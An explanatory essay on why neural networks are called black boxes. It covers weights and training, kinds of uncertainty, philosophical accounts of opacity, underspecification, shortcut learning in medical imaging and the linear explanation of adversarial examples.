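# Why neural networks are called black boxes, and what can be known about their behaviour under uncertainty

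## What is hidden and what is not in a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by doing arithmetic with a large stock of stored numbers. Programmers write the arithmetic, and an automatic procedure sets the stored numbers by working through examples. Neural networks now translate text, recognise images, write software and predict the shapes of proteins. People often call them black boxes, although anyone with a copy of a network can look at every number inside it. People usually cannot explain why those numbers produce a particular output, or predict what they will produce on an input unlike any tried before. *Opacity* means that a person cannot explain why a system behaves as it does, even with full access to its code and numbers.

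### Neurons, weights and training

A neural network is made of neurons, small calculations named after the brain cells they loosely resemble. A neuron receives several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results and usually adds one further constant. It then passes the sum through a fixed function. A very common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which *Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* (2023) defines as the function that takes any real number x to max(x, 0). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without this bend at zero, stacking neurons would achieve nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

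Neurons are arranged in *layers*, and each layer takes its numbers from the one before. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, which means only that their values are neither input nor output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, early layers in an image network might learn to detect edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. These roles emerge during training without anyone assigning them.

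Standard training uses *training data*, a set of examples with their right answers, and a *loss*, a number that measures how far an output is from the right answer. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the usual account of how these are used. The developer wants a network with a low expected loss, which is the average loss over every input the network might receive, weighted by how often each input occurs. Nobody can calculate this, because nobody has all those inputs. So the developer reduces the average loss over the training examples and hopes that the expected loss will be low too.

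Developers reduce the loss by *gradient descent*. For every weight, the program works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this a great many times. Afterwards the developer measures performance on *test data*, which are examples not used in training. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), the philosopher Eamon Duede explains that this check assumes the test examples are a random draw from the same source as the training examples. If so, a good score gives grounds for confidence about further inputs from that source, but not about inputs from anywhere else.

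### A network that a person can read

Take a network with one input, x, and two hidden neurons. The plus neuron has weight 1 and computes relu(x). The minus neuron has weight −1 and computes relu(−x). The output is their sum. If x is 3, the plus neuron gives 3, the minus neuron gives 0, and the output is 3. If x is −2, they give 0 and 2, and the output is 2. The network computes the absolute value of x, the size of a number without its sign:

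|x| = relu(x) + relu(−x)

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of how small networks store information, uses the same function as a test case because ReLU neurons can compute it so simply.

This network is fully transparent. The plus neuron handles positive numbers, the minus neuron handles negative ones, and the two are never active together. A two-line proof covers every number: if x is zero or more, the sum is x + 0, and if x is below zero, the sum is 0 + (−x). A reader can also predict the effect of damage. If the minus neuron's weight is changed to −0.9, the network stays exact for positive numbers, but its answers for negative numbers are 10% too low.

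Gradient descent can find part of the network. The two neurons stay the same, but the network now multiplies the plus neuron's result by a weight a and the minus neuron's result by a weight b before adding them. The weights start at a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, and the loss is the squared error. For the example x = 2, the correct output is 2. The network outputs 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the loss is 1. The slope of the loss with respect to a is 2 × (1 − 2) × 2 = −4. A step against the slope, one tenth of its size, moves a from 0.5 to 0.9, which raises the output to 1.8 and lowers the loss to 0.04. The minus neuron outputs 0 on this example, so b does not affect the loss and gradient descent does not change b.

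Suppose that every training example is a positive number. With small enough steps, a settles at 1 and the loss goes to zero, while b stays at 0.3. The network gets a perfect score on test data if those numbers are also positive, but for an input of −2 it returns 0.6 instead of 2. Someone who has only the test score can't detect this fault, but someone who can read the weights can see that b is 0.3 when it should be 1.

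### Billions of weights that nobody chose

Large language models, the networks that produce text by predicting what comes next, have billions of weights. The arithmetic in them is not much harder than the arithmetic above, but looking at a weight no longer shows what it is for. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to do many distinct jobs. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that the company designs the rules of training, not the specific behaviours that come out of them. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at the research organisation Redwood Research, made a similar point in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026): "you're sort of growing it."

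Size alone cannot quite explain why neural networks are opaque. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) draws a comparison with the computer proof of the Four Color Theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1977 by having a computer check 1,834 cases, running continuously for more than a month. No human can go through that calculation step by step, yet Appel and Haken knew exactly what the program was doing at every moment, because it did what they would have done by hand, only faster.

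Duede and Davey then imagine a mathematician who trains a network to sort such cases into colourable and not colourable. The network has never made a mistake on test data, and it passes all 1,834 cases in about a minute. An observer might be able to tell which case it is working on, but not how it is judging that case. The trained network is opaque even though the training procedure is well understood, and students in a first machine-learning course often write their own version of that procedure.

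Researchers can sometimes work out how a small part of a network does its task. OpenAI trained small language models while forcing the great majority of their weights to zero, which left each neuron with a few dozen connections. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of parts that could do a given task, which they call a circuit. One circuit closes quoted text in Python code with the correct mark, single or double, by detecting which mark opened the text and copying it to the end. The circuit still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed at the task when they deleted the circuit's few connections. This comes close to the standard of the two-neuron example, but only for one very small behaviour. Large parts of these models remain unexplained, even though they are much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

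### Access without understanding

Duede writes that every neural network is "fully transparent" in a mathematical sense, because all its weights are open to inspection and a computer can handle them all. But the large network, unlike the two-neuron one, is also for the most part "semantically unintelligible", meaning that its formula has no reading in terms of the things it is about. A simple statistical formula, by contrast, might predict the price of a house as a fixed sum, plus so much per square metre, plus so much per bedroom. Each number in that formula is a claim about houses that a buyer can dispute. A weight of 0.37 between two neurons deep inside a large network is usually not a claim about anything a person could name.

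Secrecy is a different problem, though the two are easily confused. Companies often withhold how they built a model, partly to protect trade secrets, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how this hampers outside researchers. Publication solves that problem, but when developers publish their weights, as some do, anyone who downloads them is still in roughly the same position as the developer, with all the numbers but no explanation of what they do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that people outside the field are often surprised to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work." Axios described the same situation in September 2026, by which time every leading laboratory had a team trying to find out what its own models were doing.

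A developer can always find out what a network will do with a particular input by running it, but even small inputs can take too many forms to test them all. A picture of ten by ten dots, each black or white, can take about 10³⁰ forms, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need some 40 trillion years. Developers therefore test a sample and infer how the network will behave on the rest. For general-purpose systems, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world.

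### Behaviour under uncertainty

The gap between running a network and understanding it matters most when the right output is in doubt. The input may be noisy or ambiguous, like a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. It may be clear but unlike anything in the training data. Or the question may be ordinary, such as the birthday of an obscure composer, but training has given the network no basis for answering it. In each case the network still produces an output, just as the half-trained network above returned 0.6 for −2. A familiar result is a language model that produces false statements in fluent prose. Many networks also attach a confidence score to an output, but the score may not be reliable.

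Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more or better data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may put both at fifty-fifty, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word. They also borrow an example from weather forecasting, in which one forecaster is very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, while another's best estimate is 20% but rests on hardly any data. A single percentage does not show which of these situations applies.

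The line between the two is less firm than these examples suggest. If two groups of patients overlap on one measurement, the doubt about a patient in the overlap looks irreducible, but a second measurement that separates the groups would remove it. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) connects the difficulty to an old disagreement in statistics over whether a probability is the stable frequency of an event or a degree of belief. What counts as reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. *Machine Learning* (2025) observes that people in the field usually use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean the doubt that remains about a model's weights after training, which more training data would reduce. This convention is sensible as long as the set-up, including the measurements, stays fixed. Under it, the coin toss stays aleatoric even if a physicist with a good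 enough camera could predict the result while the coin is in the air.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a network receives in use and those its developers trained and tested it on. Most language models are trained on far more English than any other language, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that their performance tends to fall when people write to them in other languages. A developer who tests mainly in English will not see the drop. The two-neuron network also underwent a distribution shift when it was given negative numbers. Its error there reflected epistemic uncertainty, since a few negative examples in training would have corrected b.

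### Explaining and bounding

If a network will receive such inputs, we might want an explanation of why it behaves as it does. We might also want a bound, meaning a limit that its outputs will not cross or a ceiling on how often it will be wrong. We can establish a bound without first having an explanation.

Suppose a network controls a valve, and an engineer adds a last line of code that turns any output below 0 into 0 and any output above 100 into 100. The valve setting now always stays between 0 and 100, and the engineer does not need to know why the network behaves as it does. The two-neuron network is a less trivial example. If x is between −5 and 5, each hidden neuron gives a value between 0 and 5, so the output is between 0 and 10. This is a correct *certificate*, a proof that the output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated set, and it does not use the fact that the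 network computes an absolute value. Someone who has noticed that the plus neuron and the minus neuron are never active together can lower the upper limit from 10 to 5, the actual maximum.

Researchers can also explain how a network works without being able to bound its behaviour. Besides describing the circuit for quotation marks, OpenAI partly explains how one of its small models tracks the data type of a variable in a program. This explanation predicts the model's behaviour fairly well, but it does not prove that the model will get the type right in a program that nobody has tried.

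Understanding how a network works can still help in proving better bounds on its performance. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much it helps in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small networks to pick out the largest of a handful of numbers, then used 102 different strategies to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle they report is that small, unstructured errors accumulate. These can be dismissed as noise when explaining a network, but a proof has to allow for their worst possible combined effect.

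## Where the opacity comes from

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell listed three reasons why people cannot follow an algorithm's decisions. A company may keep the algorithm's workings secret. The people affected may not know how to read code. Or the system may calculate on a scale and in a way that human reasoning cannot keep up with. Only the third reason also applies to a network's own developers. The blog essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticizes Burrell's list for giving the causes of opacity without defining opacity itself.

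Philosophers often borrow their definition of opacity from the study of computer simulations. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that matter for explaining or justifying the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Most large simulations are essentially opaque to all humans because they run through too many steps too fast.

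A complete record of the steps would not remove the opacity. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water and produced "a mountain of computer tape" in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature. Humphreys also allows that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found an exact formula for an equation that now needs simulation, so even the "essential" kind seems to depend on what mathematics is currently available.

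*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2022), by the philosopher Kathleen Creel, distinguishes three things a person might know: the algorithm, how programmers wrote it in code, and how the code ran on particular hardware and data. Someone may understand how to average a column of figures and still miss a bug that skips the last row, or a machine that rounds too early. With neural networks, the hardest of the three to know is usually the algorithm, meaning the procedure that the trained weights carry out.

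Florian Boge divides this part again into *how-opacity*, which concerns how a network changes in response to data, and *what-opacity*, which concerns what it has learned from them. He counts these as separate because researchers can study one while ignoring the other. In 2018, for instance, Chang and colleagues trained networks to spot simulated collisions that involved a hypothetical new particle. They then reweighted the data so that one quantity, the mass reconstructed from the debris, no longer helped to distinguish these collisions from others. In one version of the task, the network could then no longer tell the collisions apart. In another, it kept some ability until the physicists also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles flew off. The physicists had learned what the network relied on without following its training or examining its weights.

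Boge thinks what-opacity is unique to deep learning. Anders Søgaard, of the University of Copenhagen, denies that anything about the opacity of neural networks is unique to them, and he has a test to support this.

### Adding one property at a time

Søgaard distinguishes *prediction opacity* from *learning opacity* (his terms are inference-opacity and training-opacity). A network has prediction opacity if an expert who inspects it cannot, in general, say why it gives a particular output for a particular input. It has learning opacity if the expert cannot say how the training data led to its weights. A doctor can justify a cancer diagnosis in two corresponding ways, by pointing to a patch on an x-ray that looks like a tumour or by recalling past patients with the same symptoms who had cancer.

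Various writers have blamed five properties of deep networks for their opacity:

- size, the sheer number of weights;
- continuity, the use of graded quantities instead of clear-cut categories;
- nonlinearity, such as the bend in a ReLU;
- instrumentality, the fact that nobody has given the internal numbers a meaning;
- incrementality, the adjustment of weights after each small batch of examples, in some particular order.

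Removing one of these properties from a network would not settle which of them matters, because the network could remain hard to follow even if that property had contributed to the difficulty. Søgaard therefore starts from a model that people can follow, adds one property, and asks whether they can still follow it.

His starting models are small decision trees and small Naive Bayes classifiers. A decision tree is a nest of if-else rules: if the object is red, answer 1 for a cylinder and 0 for a box; if it is blue, answer 0 for a cylinder and 1 for a box. A Naive Bayes classifier combines probabilities, treating each piece of evidence separately. To judge whether a film review is favourable, it uses the frequency of each word in favourable and unfavourable reviews, which a person could work out by counting. Søgaard reaches these verdicts:

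| Property added | Enough for prediction opacity? | Enough for learning opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuity | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Instrumentality | No | No |
| Incrementality | No | Yes, unless the method guarantees the same result in any order |

To illustrate the effect of size, he considers a short review with four favourable words and two unfavourable ones. "These four outweigh those two" is a crude but fair explanation. With thousands of words on each side, nobody can weigh them all mentally, just as nobody can follow a decision tree with a million nested rules. Yet each number in the enlarged Naive Bayes classifier is still a frequency that anyone could recount from the data, so its learning stays transparent.

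Continuity and nonlinearity don't explain the opacity of neural networks. Naive Bayes works with continuous probabilities, and decision trees are nonlinear, yet people can easily follow small ones. Søgaard also gives an example that chains two nonlinear functions. Let f(x) be 3x + 4 when x is above 30, and x otherwise. Let g(x) be 4f(x) + 3 when f(x) is above 15, and x otherwise. The result is x for x up to 15, 4x + 3 for x above 15 and up to 30, and 12x + 19 for x above 30. No one could follow a long chain of such functions, but he attributes that to its length rather than to nonlinearity.

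Søgaard's case on instrumentality is less convincing. He compares a hidden neuron with the mass in a calculation of momentum, which is a compound of volume and density, and observes that a small decision tree could branch on such a compound and stay readable. But physicists have a name and a use for mass, whereas many neurons are *polysemantic*, responding to several things that look unrelated, perhaps because networks store more features than they have neurons (the *superposition* hypothesis). Søgaard can correctly reply that a compound of a few inputs can always be written out in full, but a reader still wouldn't know what it is for.

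To examine incrementality, he imagines two identical networks, one trained and the other given the same weights by chance when its starting weights were drawn at random. The weights are equally hard to read in both, so training history makes no difference to prediction opacity. It matters a great deal for learning opacity, because even a network with two weights may have processed millions of examples in a random order that nobody recorded, and another order might have produced different weights. The exception in the table covers methods such as ID5R, which builds a decision tree one example at a time and ends with the same tree whatever the order.

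Søgaard uses online random forests, collections of decision trees that a program updates as data arrive, to answer the objection that these properties may cause opacity in combination. The forests are instrumental and incremental, and they can be large, yet people can read the small ones. He has found no small model in the literature with prediction opacity, and he proposes, as a bold hypothesis, that none exists. He does not claim to have proved that size is the only source of opacity.

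### Size and summaries

A large network is not always opaque. Suppose someone averages the outputs of half a million copies of the two-neuron network for |x|. The combined network has a million neurons, but a program that looks for duplicates will quickly reduce it to |x|. The computer proof of the Four Color Theorem, whose many checks all follow one short procedure, is also very large but hardly opaque. Prediction opacity seems to come from the size that remains after the best available summary.

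Søgaard partly shares this view. When a large Naive Bayes classifier's answer depends on only a few inputs, a program can find them efficiently, but often the answer depends on a great many. He treats every summary as a trade-off between brevity and faithfulness, like a one-page version of *The Lord of the Rings*. Some pruning methods remove 95% of a network's weights with only a small drop in performance, but a network that starts with a million weights still has 50,000 left. Researchers can also train a small model to imitate a large one. The small model may be readable, but it explains the large one only as far as the two agree.

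How opaque a network is therefore depends largely on the tools an expert may use to inspect it. Zednik (2019) makes the corresponding point about Humphreys' essential opacity in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. He takes "impossible" in Humphreys' definition to mean impossible in practice, given a person's limited time, money and computing power, so better analytic tools reduce what is impossible to know. Software that could summarise a large network briefly and faithfully would remove most of its prediction opacity without removing any weights, but no such software exists for large language models.

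### Training as a dynamical system

Keeping complete records of training does not remove learning opacity. If a developer stores the starting weights, the data and the order in which the program used them, others can repeat the training and check the arithmetic of every step. But the replay would only produce another huge record of calculations. It would not explain, for instance, why some networks fit even the noise in their training data and still do well on test data, a phenomenon known as benign overfitting.

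Stein and Raidl (2026) address this sort of puzzle in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. They define learning opacity more broadly than Søgaard does, as a lack of understanding of how the weights develop during training, including how fast training settles and what kind of solution it reaches. They treat training as a *dynamical system*, a system whose state changes over time according to a rule. The state is the full list of weights, the rule updates them, and the training data serve as an environment. They then look in training for three properties that make complex systems in nature hard to understand.

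**Sensitivity to the starting weights.** In some natural systems, a tiny difference at the start grows into a large one. Stein and Raidl's example is a simple population model in which a generation of size x is followed by one of size 4x(1 − x). Starting values of 0.51 and 0.52 give 0.9996 and 0.9984 after one generation, but 0.530 and 0.996 after ten.

A developer draws a network's starting weights at random, and the choice of distribution can determine how well training goes. Kaiming He and colleagues showed in 2015 that a network could learn a task when its weights were drawn from one bell curve, but fail to converge when they were drawn from another that differed only in width. Glorot and Bengio had found in 2010 that the choice could change the test error by up to 12% in networks that used the S-shaped tanh function instead of the ReLU. They also studied saturation, which slows training.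 The tanh curve is almost flat at 3, where its slope is about a hundredth of its slope at 0. When a neuron's input falls on a flat part of the curve, the neuron is *saturated*. The weights that feed it then barely affect the loss, so gradient descent barely changes them.

A new distribution changes all the starting weights at once. Whether this counts as a small change is debatable, and Stein and Raidl concede that their case depends on it. They also note that a developer can know every starting weight, whereas a meteorologist can never measure the starting state of the atmosphere exactly. In machine learning, the damage is to what they call *pragmatic understanding*, the ability to anticipate the broad outcome without an exact calculation and to steer it. Developers have few principled rules for choosing a distribution and often have to guess. Still, the work on saturation improves pragmatic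 understanding, because it lets a developer foresee that training will go badly if the starting weights saturate many neurons.

**Feedback in gradient descent.** Gradient descent moves each weight according to the slope of the loss, which depends on the other weights, and those are moving too. For example, a network might multiply its input by a weight u and then by a weight v, and train on a single example whose input and right answer are both 1. The squared error is (uv − 1)², and its slope with respect to u is 2(uv − 1)v. When u is 0.1, the slope is −1.8 if v is 1 but −0.198 if v is 0.1, so u moves only about a ninth as far in the second case. Any step in u then changes the slope for v. The absolute-value network was easy to follow partly because its neurons are never active together, so its weights a and b did not affect each other's slopes.

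Researchers still struggle to find a usable theory of how individual weights develop in realistic networks, and Stein and Raidl suggest that feedback may be one reason. Without one, researchers run experiments and generalise from them. Herrmann and colleagues catalogued the problems with this approach in 2024. Experimenters often favour the results they want, concentrate on performance, leave key concepts vague and rely on statistical tests whose assumptions rarely hold. Some published results could not be reproduced. These problems add to learning opacity, but most are faults in how people do research, and better experiments would reduce them without any change in how networks learn.

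**Sensitivity to the training data.** Some sensitivity is necessary, because a network that came out the same whatever its examples were would have learned nothing. The order of the examples also affects the result. In 2009 Bengio and colleagues trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, starting with an easier set of squares, circles and equilateral triangles. The network's performance on new shapes depended on whether it had this easier start and on when the researchers switched to the harder set.

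In 2017, Koh and Liang altered one training image so slightly that nobody could see the difference. After the network was trained on the altered image, its predictions changed for 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl take this as evidence that experts cannot foresee such effects by looking at the data. They are right that looking is not enough, but Koh and Liang chose their alteration by calculation, so someone with a suitable method could foresee its effects.

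Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity in machine learning may be irreducible. They argue that sensitivity and feedback are fundamental to how networks learn, and that damping them would produce a different kind of learning. They also say that learning opacity is not a matter of cognitive limitation. This is hard to reconcile with their own account, in which the starting weights and the data are a problem because they limit pragmatic understanding. Such understanding consists of what people can anticipate without an exact calculation, which depends on their minds and their training.

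Stein and Raidl are right to use the word "may" in their conclusion. Probably nobody will ever understand a large network's training by following each weight. But a system that is hard to follow in detail can still have broader behaviour that we can describe. Ecologists have no formula for each hunt by each predator, yet they can describe mathematically how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall. Stein and Raidl recommend looking for a suitably coarse description of training. If researchers find one, only details that few people need will remain opaque.

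They also expect that progress on learning opacity would help with prediction opacity. Søgaard's pair of identical networks shows that explaining an output doesn't require knowing the network's training history, but that history can still help. Someone who knows that the absolute-value network was trained only on positive numbers has good reason to distrust its answer for −2 before reading any of its weights.

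### Opaque to whom

Zednik takes from Humphreys the idea that opacity is always relative to a person, and he illustrates it with a bank that uses machine learning to estimate the risk of a loan. The teller needs to know the order in which to type the year, month and day of a customer's birth. The official who makes the decision needs to know that a score of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. A rejected applicant wants to know which facts counted against them, and a regulator wants to know whether the system has learned to treat a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk. The engineer who has to change the system's behaviour needs to know about its internal variables. Zednik notes that even the engineer may be wrong to look at single weights, because networks often represent abstract properties that do not correspond to individual weights.

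The same system can therefore be transparent enough for the teller and opaque to the regulator. Zednik adds that some of these people would do better to study the world outside the network than its internals. The applicant's question is about incomes, addresses and repayments, and a list of weights wouldn't answer it. Zednik seems right about what the answer should mention, but it also has to be true of the network. A regulator who sees that refusals correlate with foreign birthplaces does not yet know whether the network responds to birthplace or to something that accompanies it, such as a home address. To find out, the regulator has to make controlled changes to the inputs or examine the network's internals.

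Søgaard asks what a network is opaque in comparison with. He imagines a doctor who has seen sleep apnoea only in patients with bushy eyebrows, and who diagnoses it in a man with bushy eyebrows and some of the symptoms. She may not know whether the eyebrows influenced her, since people's reports about their own reasoning are often unreliable. Nobody can print out the steps her brain took, but they can print out all of a network's steps, so the network is less opaque in this respect. That matters to a hospital choosing between them, although it doesn't make the printout any easier to understand.

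### Choosing not to look

Being unable to understand the inside of a system is different from not needing to. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, two groups of agents on a board move according to the neighbours they prefer. Even a modest preference for neighbours of the same group divides the board into separate areas. The philosopher Emily Sullivan points out that we can learn from this model without knowing which programming language it uses, or even whether it runs on a computer, because a chessboard would do. Similarly, an engineer can limit a valve setting to between 0 and 100 without knowing how the network produced it.

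Deliberate black-boxing of this kind is harmless as long as the user's purpose does not depend on the details left out. Users of Schelling's model can also recover those details, because the rules explain why a particular agent moved. A bank that ranks applicants with a large network may likewise have no need to look inside it until a court asks the bank to justify a refusal, and the bank may then discover that it was never able to look inside.

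Some philosophers have proposed that scientists treat opaque systems purely as instruments and judge them by their results. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel sides with the computer scientists who find this unsatisfying. Scientists who cannot see how a system works lose explanations they want and find it harder to detect artefacts, which are results that come from the machinery and not from the thing under study.

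## Why good test results do not reveal how a network will fail

Developers usually judge a network first by its score on test data. Suppose a network correctly labels 950 of 1,000 test images drawn at random from some source. Its accuracy on further images from that source is then almost certainly between 93% and 97%. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats such a result as a contract about average performance on future data from the same source.

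A network's 95% accuracy on a test of 1,000 images does not show whether it will classify any particular image correctly. It would get the same score if its mistakes were scattered across all sorts of images, or if it failed only on night-time images, got every one of them wrong, and they made up one in twenty of the test images. The test would also probably miss a fault that affects only one image in 100,000.

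### Equal scores, different networks

The absolute-value network trained on positive numbers returned 0.6 for −2 only because its weight b happened to start at 0.3. If b had started at 0.9, the network would have returned 1.8. Both versions get a perfect score on positive numbers, so a developer can't use that score to choose between them. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* when it could produce many networks that do about equally well on test data. Which of these networks the developer gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the *random seed*, the number from which a program generates its random choices, including the starting weights.

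A simple model of an epidemic illustrates the problem. The model has two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days they remain infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts reveal only that difference. The rate is 0.2 a day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, but also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. In the first case, each infected person initially infects three others and, if nobody intervenes, 30% of the population is infected at the peak. In the second, each person initially infects 1.4 others and the peak without intervention is below 5%. Someone who has only the early data can't tell which epidemic is coming.

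To look for the same problem in large networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed. The researchers then gave them *stress tests*, which use inputs chosen to differ from the training data. Some inputs were heavily corrupted versions of the ordinary test images, and others came from ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and arrangements.

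| Test images | Average accuracy of the 50 networks | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The networks' scores differed from one another more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A network's score on ordinary images was a poor guide to its score on corrupted ones, and its score on one kind of corruption was a poor guide to its score on another.

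Underspecification explains only part of the loss, however. The networks lost 56 points on average when the images were pixelated. Most of that loss came from the distribution shift, which hurt all of them, while the seed moved each network only a few points above or below a very low average. The seed has more effect on which mistakes a network makes. Two networks from the set gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary images and 51% of the ObjectNet images. A developer who replaced one with the other would get almost the same test score but noticeably different errors.

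ResNet-50 was already an old design in 2020, so D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger network trained on far more images. It scored 86.2% on the ordinary test and did much better than ResNet-50 on corrupted images. But copies of the larger network still disagreed on a quarter of the ObjectNet images, and their scores on images with altered contrast varied about twenty times as much as their ordinary scores.

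The same thing happened with medical networks. The researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only the random starting weights of the final stage of training. The training images came from four types of camera. On images from a fifth type, the networks' performance varied more than it did on the standard test. Two networks with nearly identical calibration on the four familiar types had clearly different calibration on the fifth. A clinic using the fifth type could not have learned of these differences from the standard test results.

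Researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. Every version's ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then tested whether the versions associated professions with gender, which the task did not require. For example, they checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". The correlation between these gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some versions but only 0.3 in others.

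D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for every required behaviour that the ordinary test does not guarantee. This is sensible, but testers can only test for behaviours they have thought of. Results on one stress test barely predicted results on another, so passing those tests is little evidence that a network has the other required behaviours.

### Shortcuts that raise the score

An underspecified procedure may produce a good network or a bad one with the same score. Sometimes the bad network scores higher. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest x-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and kept x-rays from a third, in Indiana, for testing. They measured performance by *AUC*, the chance that a network scores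 a randomly chosen x-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network gets 1.

The network trained on both hospital systems reached an AUC of 0.931 on new x-rays from those two systems, but only 0.815 on x-rays from Indiana. This is probably because pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai, where it appeared in 34.2% of x-rays, than at the NIH, where it appeared in 1.2%. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases in the combined data, while the NIH supplied 80% of the x-rays without pneumonia. A rule that ignores the lungs and scores every Mount Sinai x-ray above every NIH one gets an AUC of 0.861.

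Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital system an x-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two systems. They also tested the pneumonia network on each system separately, where recognising the hospital is no help, and its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The figure of 0.931 was measured correctly, but anyone who took it to show how well the network detected pneumonia from the lungs would have been badly misled.

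The fact that one network can recognise hospitals does not prove that another used this ability to detect pneumonia. To test this, Zech and colleagues assembled artificial collections of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When pneumonia was equally common in both systems, the trained network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test data. When pneumonia was about ten times as common in one system as in the other, the network scored higher on its own test data but not in Indiana. This is good evidence that the network used a *shortcut*, a pattern that helps it answer correctly in the training data but has no reliable connection to the task.

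The exact size of the drop in Indiana is less certain because the data included only 39 x-rays with pneumonia. The true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained at a single hospital system showed no significant drop in Indiana, which fits the explanation, since a network trained on only one system's x-rays can't learn to tell two systems apart. However, a modest drop would be hard to detect with so few cases. The shortcut was created by pooling data from several hospitals, which is a natural remedy for narrow training data.

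D'Amour and colleagues mention a similar case from 2019, in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The ink showed which lesions a doctor had judged suspicious, perhaps using information that was not in the picture. A network that ignored the ink would therefore have scored lower on the test, even though it would have been more useful to a doctor who had not yet judged the lesion. In cases like these, a developer who picks the network with the best test score picks one that has the fault.

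Performance can also drop within the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) studied a network that detected COVID-19 in chest x-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 for patients from roughly the first year of the pandemic, and 0.67 for a second group from the same institution whose x-rays were collected over a mostly later period.

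### Small changes in the worst direction

A new camera or a new hospital changes the inputs without anyone intending to cause mistakes, but an *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network get it wrong. By 2014, researchers had found altered photographs that looked identical to the originals but fooled the best networks of the time. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that the networks were fooled because they were too linear. Many had suspected that they were too nonlinear, with outputs that changed sharply between one input and the next.

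Their argument needs only a weighted sum. Take a neuron with 1,000 inputs whose weights have an average size of 0.1, some positive and some negative. Someone now shifts every input by 0.01, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every shift pushes the sum in the same direction, by 0.001 on average, so the total change is

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0

No input has moved by more than 0.01, yet the sum has moved by 1. With 100,000 such inputs, it would move by 100. An image has many pixels, so changes too small to see can add up to a large effect.

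The size of the change depends on the direction of the shifts. If each input moved up or down at random, most of the shifts would cancel, and the sum would typically change by only about 0.03. A developer who tests a network on noisy images may therefore find that it performs well, but learn almost nothing about the worst case.

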